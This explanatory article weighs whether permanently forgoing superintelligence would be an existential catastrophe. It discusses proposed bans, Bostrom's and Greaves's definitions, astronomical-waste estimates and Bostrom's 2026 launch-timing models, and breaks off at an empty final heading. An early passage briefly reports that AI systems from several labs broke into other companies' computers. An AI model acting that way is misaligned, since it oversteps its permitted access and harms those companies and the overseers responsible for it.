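# Forgoing advanced AI forever as a loss of humanity's potential

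## What forgoing advanced AI for good would mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking, from scientific research to planning and persuasion. Nobody has built it yet. To forgo or relinquish it is to decide not to build it, and the choice is permanent if nobody ever does. Some philosophers and technologists think that forgoing it permanently would be one of the worst things that could happen to humanity, perhaps as bad as extinction, even if people went on living comfortably for as long as the Earth could support them. Others think it would be prudent, unlikely to last, or no great loss.

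The question became practical in 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that summer that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. By September there were bills against superintelligence in both the United States and the United Kingdom, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the American bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament had asked Andy Burnham to back a ban put forward by Alex Sobel, and that the government answered that this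 was not the right approach.

The scope of such a ban depends on how it defines the AI it forbids. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doesn't define superintelligence precisely because his argument doesn't require it, but legislators must specify what they are banning. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower threshold than greatly exceeding the best humans. A law that used it would also forbid AI of roughly human ability, so humanity could lose more than it would by forgoing superintelligence alone.

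### Four policies

A short pause is meant to be temporary, so it would not forgo advanced AI for good. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months.

A ban with lifting conditions has no set end date and lasts until those conditions are met. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, are among those who have called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes their statement in a draft bill. This too is a pause in the sense that its supporters can say when it should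 end. But if scientists never agree, or the public never supports development, the ban becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should be.

An indefinite ban has no end date and no conditions for lifting it, but its supporters may disagree about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everybody, and they propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet Bostrom points out that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

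Permanent renunciation is the decision that humanity should never build superintelligence, whatever later generations learn about making it safe. Calling a ban permanent in a statute does not make it so, since a later legislature can repeal it. Because later legislatures decide how long a ban lasts, one meant to be permanent might end after thirty years, and a conditional ban might still be in force after everyone who expected it to be temporary has died.

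The claim that forgoing superintelligence would be as bad as extinction is about forgoing it permanently. It is an argument against a pause, a conditional ban or an indefinite ban only to the extent that these are likely to become permanent. Someone who opposes a six-month pause on these grounds therefore also needs to explain how the pause would become permanent, or what harm the six-month delay would itself do.

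### Existential catastrophe

The comparison with extinction comes from a body of work that Bostrom began in 2002 with *Existential Risks*. That paper defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) specified that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is for desirable development. An existential catastrophe is the event itself rather than the risk of it. "Humanity" in these definitions includes any intelligent descendants humans may have, biological or not.

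Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020): an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because extinction would destroy humanity's potential and so Ord doesn't need to mention it separately. In passages that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reproduces, Ord writes that the greater part of the potential must be gone, with very little remaining. By that standard, permanently losing a tenth of what humanity might have achieved would be an enormous loss but not an existential catastrophe.

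Neither definition requires physical destruction. Ord draws a comparison with parents who decide not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at the time, but the parents may have closed off most of what the child could have become. He adds that an "irrevocable relinquishment" of further technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. His conclusion depends on that condition, and it concerns giving up all further technological progress. Superintelligence is only one technology, though many others may depend on it.

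Bostrom uses the idea of technological maturity to classify the ways in which things could go permanently wrong. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly achieve. He supposes that such a civilisation could settle space with self-replicating probes, rework human biology, run detailed emulations of human brains on computers and build superintelligent minds. The classification depends only on whether, and how, humanity gets close to that maximum, not on how large a future this would make possible.

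| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilisation collapses and never recovers |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismal way that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace all conscious beings |
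| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | A hostile alien civilisation attacks |

Forgoing advanced AI forever falls under permanent stagnation, in the subclass Bostrom calls plateauing, where progress flattens out at a level perhaps somewhat above today's but far below maturity. (The other subclasses are a collapse without recovery and an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding.) The usual fears about building superintelligence fall under extinction and flawed realization instead. Bostrom's example of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would be a narrower case.

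Forgoing superintelligence rules out only one technology, so it would not leave humanity on a plateau if people could get close to the technological ceiling by other means, with ordinary software, better biology and a great deal of time. Bostrom also explains in a note that a mature civilisation need not deploy every advanced technology, so long as it could develop and deploy them easily and quickly if it decided to. A society that had mastered everything else and could readily build superintelligence, but had chosen not to, might therefore count as mature. Humanity is not in that position today, and the kind of ban Yudkowsky and Soares want would move it further away, because it would also cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms.

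Superintelligence might also never arrive even if nobody gives it up. Bostrom distinguished these cases in 2002 under the heading of "crunches", his term at the time for futures in which human life continues but its potential is permanently blocked. In one scenario, a world government or some other frozen social order stops technological progress. In another, which he calls technological arrest, the engineering proves too hard. Exhausted resources after a collapse could have the same effect. People in these worlds might have equally few possibilities, but there is a decision to praise or blame, and perhaps to reverse, only if somebody stopped the work.

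The difference between never inventing superintelligence and closing it off may even affect what counts as a catastrophe. Greaves observes that a catastrophe is naturally understood as an event, and that never achieving something is literally a non-event. In her example, humanity's never settling space might not count as a catastrophe, but an event that made settlement much less likely still could. By the same reasoning, a treaty that closed off superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe even if a mere failure to invent it were not.

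Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, and he says that existential catastrophes are not by definition bad. One could be a good thing if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise have happened. So a person can accept that forgoing advanced AI forever is an existential catastrophe in his sense and still think it the best choice available, for example because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

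Greaves favours a definition on which that combination is harder to hold. She works with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by how probable each one is, and counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Applied to a ban, the condition is:

E(before) − E(ban) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

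Here E(before) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(ban) is its expected value given the ban, E(extinction) is its value if humanity died out at once and painlessly, and α is a large fraction; Greaves would accept 90% or 50%. Suppose the future is worth 100 as things stand, 10 under a ban and 0 after extinction, and α is 50%. The ban lowers the expected value by 90, which is above the threshold of 50, so it is a catastrophe. If superintelligence is so dangerous that the future as things stand is worth only 15, the same ban lowers the expected value by 5, which is below the threshold of 7.5, so it is not a catastrophe. Classifying a ban under this definition therefore requires an estimate of what would happen without it.

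Under the same approach, the loss need not be strictly permanent. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out, and she still counts it as an existential catastrophe. A ban on advanced AI that later generations had a 1% chance of lifting could also qualify if the loss were large enough.

### Whose good counts

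How much would be lost on a plateau depends on whose lives one counts. On an impersonal view, the good of all possible future lives matters, including lives that may never begin. If a couple is deciding whether to have a child, someone with this view thinks the happiness the child would enjoy is itself a reason to have it, alongside whatever the parents want for themselves.

On a person-affecting view, we should judge a choice by how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. If parents don't buy their daughter the glasses she needs, she is worse off, but if they decide against a second child, there is no second child to be worse off. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom uses a somewhat stricter version that considers only the interests of people who already exist.

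What counts as a catastrophe can differ between these views. If humanity never spreads beyond Earth, far fewer people will live than could have, which is a loss on the impersonal view. On a person-affecting view it may be little or no loss, and Greaves notes that it is unclear what such views imply even about extinction. But timing can matter more on a person-affecting view. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that if "desirable" means desirable for the people now alive, then even a perfectly smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years in the future would itself be a major existential risk, because nearly all of those people would die before it came unless medicine or the freezing of bodies saved them. He left open whether the word should be defined that way.

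### Background risk and transition risk

If humanity forgoes superintelligence, it still faces background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Transition risk is the one-off chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. *The Precipice* uses the term "transition risk", and some writers call background risk "state risk" because it comes from remaining in a vulnerable state.

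Bostrom illustrates the difference with a heart patient. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day, and the chances add up. The operation poses a much larger risk within a few hours, but a patient who survives it can expect years of better health. Waiting makes sense if a more skilful surgeon may soon be available, but it makes less sense the faster the disease advances.

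*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* models this trade-off mathematically (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). In its simplest form, if the background risk is b per year, people wait t years, and the transition risk after the wait is r, the chance of coming through both is (1 − b)^t × (1 − r). If b is 0.1%, building at once with a transition risk of 10% gives a 90% chance of coming through. Over a fifty-year wait, the background risk adds up to about 5%. If safety research has cut the transition risk to 5% by then, the chance is still about 90%. If research has cut it to 1%, the chance rises to about 94%, but if it has cut it only to 8%, the chance falls to about 88%.

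Forgoing advanced AI forever would remove the risk of the transition to it, but the background risk of catastrophe would remain for as long as there are people. If that risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. The rate might change, however, and a wiser or better defended civilisation might lower it. Individuals also face ordinary ageing, which Bostrom counts as part of the hazard of waiting. Ageing kills nearly everyone within a century, even if civilisation never suffers a catastrophe.

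## The view that never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe

Suppose humanity forgoes superintelligence and nothing else ever goes badly wrong. People live on Earth in reasonable comfort until the brightening Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. On one influential line of reasoning, that history would still be an existential catastrophe, because nearly everything humanity could have achieved would never happen. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

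1. The future that humanity could attain is vast, and vastly more valuable than any future confined to Earth.
2. Most of that value depends on mature technology.
3. Humanity cannot have mature technology without superintelligence.
4. So if humanity forgoes superintelligence permanently, it loses nearly all the value its future could have had.

The first two premises come from Bostrom's 2013 paper, where he argues that permanent stagnation is comparable in seriousness to extinction. He reasons that mature technology would turn matter and energy into valuable things far more efficiently than present technology does, and would let a civilisation gather far more of both by settling space. He also suggests that permanently closing off any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe, so he was already willing to apply the term to the loss of a single line of development.

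The third premise could be a claim about means, that people will never get close to the technological ceiling without superintelligence's help. Or it could be true by definition, because a mature civilisation in Bostrom's sense could build superintelligent minds, so a humanity that cannot build them is not yet mature. The definition removes the need for evidence for the third premise, but it makes the second premise harder to defend. Someone would then have to show that most of the future's value depends on the ability to build superintelligence, rather than just on other mature technology, such as starships and far better medicine. The argument is informative about the world only if the claim about means is true, and that depends on what people could eventually invent unaided.

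### How large the future could be

To quantify the first premise, Bostrom assumes that people's lives usually have positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also takes the impersonal view and assumes that a life of a given length and quality counts the same whenever it occurs. On these assumptions, the value of a future grows in proportion to the amount of life in it.

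His smallest estimate leaves out space travel and digital minds. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a hundred years each.

Bostrom next considers the part of the expanding universe that travellers from Earth could ever reach. He supposes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years, which gives 10^34 years of life. For his third estimate, he replaces biological people with emulations of human brains. He assumes that a computer powered by a star could perform 10^42 operations per second, that a human brain performs about 10^17, and that stars last five billion years on average. This gives 10^54 years of life as the emulated people would experience it. Bostrom presents the two larger figures as lower bounds, though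 he grants that the assumptions about habitable planets are debatable.

The comparison with extinction depends on these larger figures. Bostrom takes the billion years from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that a nuclear war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent the rest of human history. But a humanity that forgoes superintelligence and survives on Earth would still have those billion years. Parfit's argument shows why extinction would be terrible even if nobody ever left Earth, but it gives no reason to think that forgoing superintelligence would be nearly as bad.

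If the reachable universe counts, an Earth-bound future would contain only 10^18 ÷ 10^34 = 10^−16 of the biological life that was possible, about the same share as one second in 300 million years. Using the estimate for emulated minds, the share is 10^−36.

Fractions this small stay small even if the estimates are far off. If there were only a 1% chance that people could ever settle the reachable universe, an Earth-bound future would still contain only about 10^−14 of the expected total. Bostrom warns in a note that theories which add up value have unresolved problems with infinite quantities and extremely small probabilities, but a 1% chance is not extremely small. The fraction would also be tiny if people could settle only a much smaller region. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, partly because aliens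 are more likely to have already occupied part of a larger region. With about 10^13 stars and 10^10 people living around each, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once, or 10^14 times the billion he assumes for Earth.

### Where the gain comes from

None of these estimates includes superintelligent minds. The 10^34 figure is for ordinary biological people, and all of its gain over an Earth-bound future comes from having more planets. The 10^54 figure combines settling other stars with running minds on computers, but Bostrom's assumptions also give a figure for the Sun alone. Computers powered by the Sun could run 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^25 minds at once. Over five billion years, that would be 5 × 10^34 years of life, more than biological people could have in the whole reachable universe.

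| Future | Years of life | Share an Earth-bound future would have |
|---|---|---|
| Biological people on Earth | 10^18 | All of it |
| Biological people across the reachable universe | 10^34 | 10^−16 |
| Emulated people around the Sun only | 5 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^−17 |
| Emulated people across the reachable universe | 10^54 | 10^−36 |

Superintelligence matters to the argument as a means of reaching these futures. If people could design starships without it, however slowly, and then live on the planets they found, they would not necessarily lose any of the 10^34 years by forgoing it. Emulated people need not be superintelligent either. But a computer able to run 10^25 of them could presumably also run a superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence strict enough to last might have to forbid such computers.

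Superintelligence might also be the only way for anyone to have far richer lives than people do now, whether superintelligent minds themselves or people they help. If so, never building it would be a loss even in a fully settled universe, and Bostrom's figures would not include that loss because they only count lives.

On the largest figure, a civilisation of biological people spread across the whole reachable universe would have only 10^−20 of the life that emulation could provide. Anyone who relies on that figure to condemn an Earth-bound future must also accept that this civilisation would have lost nearly everything. One could accept that, or take it as a sign that adding up lives is a poor guide to value at this scale, as some moral theories imply.

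The argument does not require strict utilitarianism, though. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom allows that a good life may consist of meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty as well as happiness. He thinks a similar conclusion follows as long as a significant part of what is good keeps growing with the number of good lives.

Bostrom's 2013 paper also gives reasons that don't depend on counting future lives. It quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the shared project of humanity's future, including its search for knowledge and for a more just society. Bostrom adds that we may not yet know what the best future would be, so it is valuable to keep our options open. Both are reasons against closing off superintelligence forever, but they don't make doing so as bad as extinction. People on a technological plateau could continue most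 of the projects Adams describes, while extinction would end all of them.

### Who accepts the conclusion

Bostrom's 2013 paper is about stagnation in general. He applied the idea to AI more directly in a 2023 interview with Florence Read for UnHerd, a British website. He told her it would be "tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", and that he thought all the paths to really great futures ultimately lead through superintelligence. He still thought a permanent ban was unlikely, though less so than a year before, and said it "could be very bad".

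He did not call such a ban an existential catastrophe in that interview, but he had explained earlier in it that the term covers humanity getting permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state". If every really great future requires superintelligence, a truly permanent ban would seem to fit that description. His remark about the paths to great futures is a version of the third premise, and he gave little argument for it. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats forgoing superintelligence as dangerous in its own right, but it leaves the impersonal case for later work.

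Some readers thought Bostrom was recanting his years of warnings about AI in the interview. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that this was highly misleading, since Bostrom had spent roughly the first 80% of the conversation on the dangers and still wanted people to be slightly more worried than they were. Mowshowitz also saw nothing unusual in the claim that never building superintelligence would be tragic. He agreed with it and could not think of anyone worried about extinction from AI who explicitly disagreed.

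That is one writer's impression of his own circle, but he gives an example. He quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that the institute's leaders thought never building AGI would be the worst catastrophe in history and would mean losing nearly all of the future's value. These leaders are among the people who most want to stop AI development now. Bensinger saw no conflict between the two positions. He thought that rushing to superintelligence and never building it would both be catastrophically bad, and that society was far more likely to do too little about the danger than too much.

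People who agree that never building AI would be tragic may still disagree greatly about how much would be lost. Mowshowitz considers it far less tragic than everyone dying. If he had to choose between building AI and never building it, he would accept a risk of extinction above 2% but far below 50%. If extinction is worth nothing, someone who maximises expected value and would accept a risk of at most 30% must think that a future without AI is worth 70% as much as a successful future with it. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks a future without AI is worth almost nothing by comparison should accept a 90% risk of extinction if the only alternative is never to build. But Mowshowitz may not be maximising expected value. He may think it especially wrong to gamble with the lives of everyone now alive, however large the potential gain.

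*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that never developing advanced AI would be roughly as great a loss as extinction. (Longtermists think that improving the far future should be a moral priority.) In its first scenario, badly designed AI destroys humanity this century and the value of the future is zero. In its second, a frightened humanity never develops advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as people do today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills everyone. The essay assumes that this second future achieves 10^−9 of the value that was possible. That is enormous in absolute terms, since it includes the lives of everyone in those 100,000 years, but both futures fall short of one that achieves half of what was possible by almost the same amount.

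The figure of 10^−9 is high by Bostrom's standards. A population of eight billion lasting 100,000 years would live about 10^15 years in total, or 10^−19 of what biological people could live in the reachable universe. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that a future without advanced AI would mean perpetual technological stagnation, not on the choice of a small enough number.

The author gives three main reasons for this: AI could speed up scientific projects that might otherwise take thousands of years, help deal with other threats to humanity, and run the machinery of interstellar settlement. The first reason is weak on the essay's own terms, because a project that took people five thousand years would still be finished long before the asteroid arrived. Slow progress would destroy potential only if a disaster came first, or if some problems were beyond human ability no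 matter how long people worked on them. The essay's definition of "advanced AI" also requires only that a system can plan and act with an awareness of its strategic situation, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Even if humanity needs AI of that kind, it might still be able to forgo superintelligence.

### A society that could build superintelligence and abstains

The argument is hardest to apply to people who could build superintelligence but keep deciding not to. As explained above, they might already be technologically mature on Bostrom's account. They may then have lost nothing permanently, since any later generation could decide to build superintelligence.

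Societies a little further from maturity are less clear cases. Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation depends only on whether humanity ever reaches maturity, but his explanation of why stagnation would be so bad refers to the permanent destruction of humanity's *opportunity* to reach it. A society might be fifty years of research away from superintelligence, with each generation freely voting against doing the research until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. That society would fit the definition because it never reaches maturity, even though it had the opportunity for almost all of its history.

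Whether these voters have destroyed humanity's potential depends on what "potential" means, and Greaves considers several definitions. If it means the value of the best future still possible, the voters have left it intact. The same is true if it means how well things could be expected to go if humanity acted as well as possible, because acting that well might include building superintelligence once it was safe.

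Greaves rejects both meanings of "potential". Under the first, hardly anything could destroy humanity's potential, because some remote chance of recovery nearly always remains. The second leaves out permanent dictatorships, which are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well under them.

She prefers to measure potential by expected value, and the result then depends on how likely the voters are to change their minds. If each generation of thirty years had an independent 1% chance of reversing the decision, it would have about a 72% chance of lasting a thousand years but only about a 4% chance of lasting ten thousand. A society that survived that long would probably build superintelligence eventually, so its repeated refusals would have reduced the expected value of its future only slightly.

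Unlike the free voters, people under a regime that could never be removed would have lost the power to decide differently. Bostrom mentions ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation as methods that might make a government impossible to overthrow. If such a government kept humanity below technological maturity, the result would be permanent stagnation. If it had mature technology but permanently prevented people from putting it to good use, Bostrom would classify the result as a flawed realization.

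Even if a ban would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, it is not necessarily the wrong choice. His rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule counts both extinction and permanent stagnation as failures. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 40% chance of going well, and that humanity has no other way to reach maturity. A ban that is certain to last forever has no chance of success, so the rule favours building, despite a 60% risk of extinction. But if there is a 50% chance that a later generation will lift the ban, and a 90% chance that it will then succeed, the ban has a 45% chance of success and the rule favours it. Under the rule, how long success takes does not matter, and *Astronomical Waste* estimates that reducing existential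 risk by even one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

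## The view that forgoing superintelligence costs people now alive their lives

Waiting ten million years to make superintelligence slightly safer may be worthwhile on the impersonal view, but everyone now alive would die long before the wait ended. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published in February 2026, Bostrom works out what timing would be best for people now alive. He concludes that, under a wide range of assumptions, they should accept a considerable risk that superintelligence kills them, because ageing and disease will kill nearly all of them without it.

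Bostrom is partly arguing against writers who compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Declining to build it would not make people safe the way putting down the gun does, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He therefore prefers his comparison with the heart patient, who will die without an operation, and he builds models to work out how long humanity should wait before building superintelligence.

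On this view, it matters much less whether a ban is permanent, because a seventy-year-old would lose about as much from a fifty-year moratorium as from a permanent one.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. If it never does, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding.

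He assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine could give everyone the health of a 20-year-old and keep them that way. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in any year. If the chance stayed at about 0.07% for life, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400 years. He considers this estimate conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too.

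Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold is so high because people stand to gain a life 35 times as long as the one they are risking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%. The case for accepting very high risks therefore depends on superintelligence curing ageing, which the paper takes as a premise.

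The calculation also includes no outcome worse than death. One reader on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, objected that superintelligence might instead leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after success would be good, the threshold would fall to about 49%. But failure might also be milder than in the model. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would not necessarily kill everybody.

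### How long to wait

People could also launch later, once research has made superintelligence safer. Bostrom's timing model uses these quantities:

- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- p0 is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that probability. If research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
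- t is the number of years until the launch.

After t years the risk has fallen to p0e^(−rt), and the number of years a person can expect to live is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt))/m1

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years they would then have. E(t) is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when

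p0e^(−rt) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Solving for t gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

The left side of the equation before the solution is the remaining risk, and p0 does not appear on the right side. So under the model, people should wait until the risk has fallen to a level that does not depend on the initial risk. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and that level is about 19%. Reaching it takes about 0.7 years from an initial risk of 20% and about 9.4 years from 50%. After that, people would lose more from ordinary deaths during another year of research than they would gain from a safer launch.

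| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31.4 years comes from the formula. Bostrom's own table repeats the neighbouring figure of 14.3 there, apparently by mistake.)

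In the model, the best wait before launching superintelligence is short when research reduces the risk quickly, because the risk soon falls far enough. It can also be short when research is very slow, because few people now alive would live to benefit from it. If research cuts the risk by 1% of its remaining level each year, halving a 50% risk would take about 69 years, and more than four-fifths of the people now alive would die in the meantime. Their best option in the model is therefore to launch immediately and accept a 50% chance that everyone dies. Never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and research does almost nothing to reduce it.

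The exact figure of 1,400 years matters little to the timing. If successful superintelligence let people live for a million years, the wait with a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress would shrink only from 9.4 years to 9.1. But if it gave them just 60 years instead of 40, they should wait almost 20.

### Discounting and caution

So far, a year of life in the thirtieth century has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about things simply because they are further off, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3% a year. A further 1,400 years of expected life is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. With this discounting, superintelligence less than doubles the value of people's remaining lives, and the highest risk worth taking in the launch-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%.

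Life might also be better after a successful launch. If it were twice as good, people would have more reason to hurry, but making it a thousand times as good would not change the timing much further, because people would still want to improve their chances of surviving to enjoy it.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He therefore values a life in proportion to its (discounted and quality-adjusted) length raised to the power 0.74, an exponent based on studies in health economics. This still implies a fairly high tolerance for risk. Leaving discounting aside, someone with 40 years left would accept an even chance of immediate death if the other outcome were a little over 102 more years of life.

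The table adds these considerations one at a time. The waits are Bostrom's, for an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. His formulas give the thresholds for launching now.

| What the model includes | Highest risk at which launching now beats never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discounting as well | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
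| Life twice as good after launch as well | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Diminishing value of extra years as well | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

The launch-or-never threshold varies widely, so 97% is a poor summary of the paper. The best wait varies less, and in all four versions people launch while there is still at least a 15% chance that everyone dies.

### Who gains from an early launch

These calculations are for an average person, but an old person has less time to wait than a young one. The same formula applies to individuals if their yearly chance of dying is treated as constant. If research removes 10% of the risk each year and there is no discounting, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch once the risk falls below about 48%, while someone who expects to live sixty more should wait until it falls below about 13%. People who are poor or miserable also have less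 to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this weighting would usually favour an earlier launch, since the sick, the old and the poor are among those who would benefit most. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, and replies that people there still have fewer years left on average.

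The strongest reason to launch later comes from what he calls the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but living much longer adds little. Old people would then have little to gain from a longer life, while a failed launch could kill young people decades before they reached seventy. The best launch date would therefore be considerably later.

Bostrom rejects the full cup view. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and declining abilities, all of which could end if medicine can restore youth. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is evidence that very old people value staying alive, even in poor health. It is weaker evidence that a person would value their ninth century as much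 as their first, and the large thresholds depend on the value of such late centuries.

### Pausing with a finished system

Bostrom expects safety research to progress quickly once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use its abilities to help with the work. Until then, they can study only weaker systems. He expects progress to slow as the easier problems run out.

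In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. When the system arrives, the annual rate rises to 70% for about four months, then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. An initial risk of 50% falls to about 39% by the time the system arrives. The best choice in the model is then to pause for 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 20%.

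If people could also speed up development, their best choice in the same model would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 26%. They would accept six extra percentage points of risk to launch five years earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then being prepared to slow down before using it fully.

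He adds safety tests in another version. Nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. People launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%.

This all depends on rates that Bostrom chose for illustration. If researchers learned most of what they needed from weaker systems, there would be less reason to hurry through the earlier stage. The recommendation also works only if someone can stop once the system exists, when competitors may be only months behind.

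Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and he endorses no policy. He leaves out the impersonal view and subjects he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. His models also assume that someone can choose the launch date, whereas a real attempt to delay might push the work into secrecy, provoke conflict or become permanent by accident.

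### Tolerating a high risk of death

One LessWrong commenter attacked the 97% threshold using a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The launch-or-never model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, but if future generations matter even slightly, the first is worse because it will probably leave nobody to have descendants.

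Bostrom replied that he meant only to show that people would have a higher life expectancy if they took a 97% risk, not that the risk was acceptable. His later models account for some factors the simple one ignores. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes were equally good. A lottery of that kind would also leave some people with far longer lives than others, which matters to anyone who cares about equality.

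The first reply addresses the 97% figure, but the commenter's comparison also applies to the later models, since they still accept risks of 15% or more. The second reply depends on a moral distinction between killing people and exposing them to a risk of death. Many people accept this distinction, but a calculation of life expectancy doesn't include it. Someone who uses it to reject the lottery should also consider whether it counts against a company that knowingly launches a system with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

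### Children and the future of humanity

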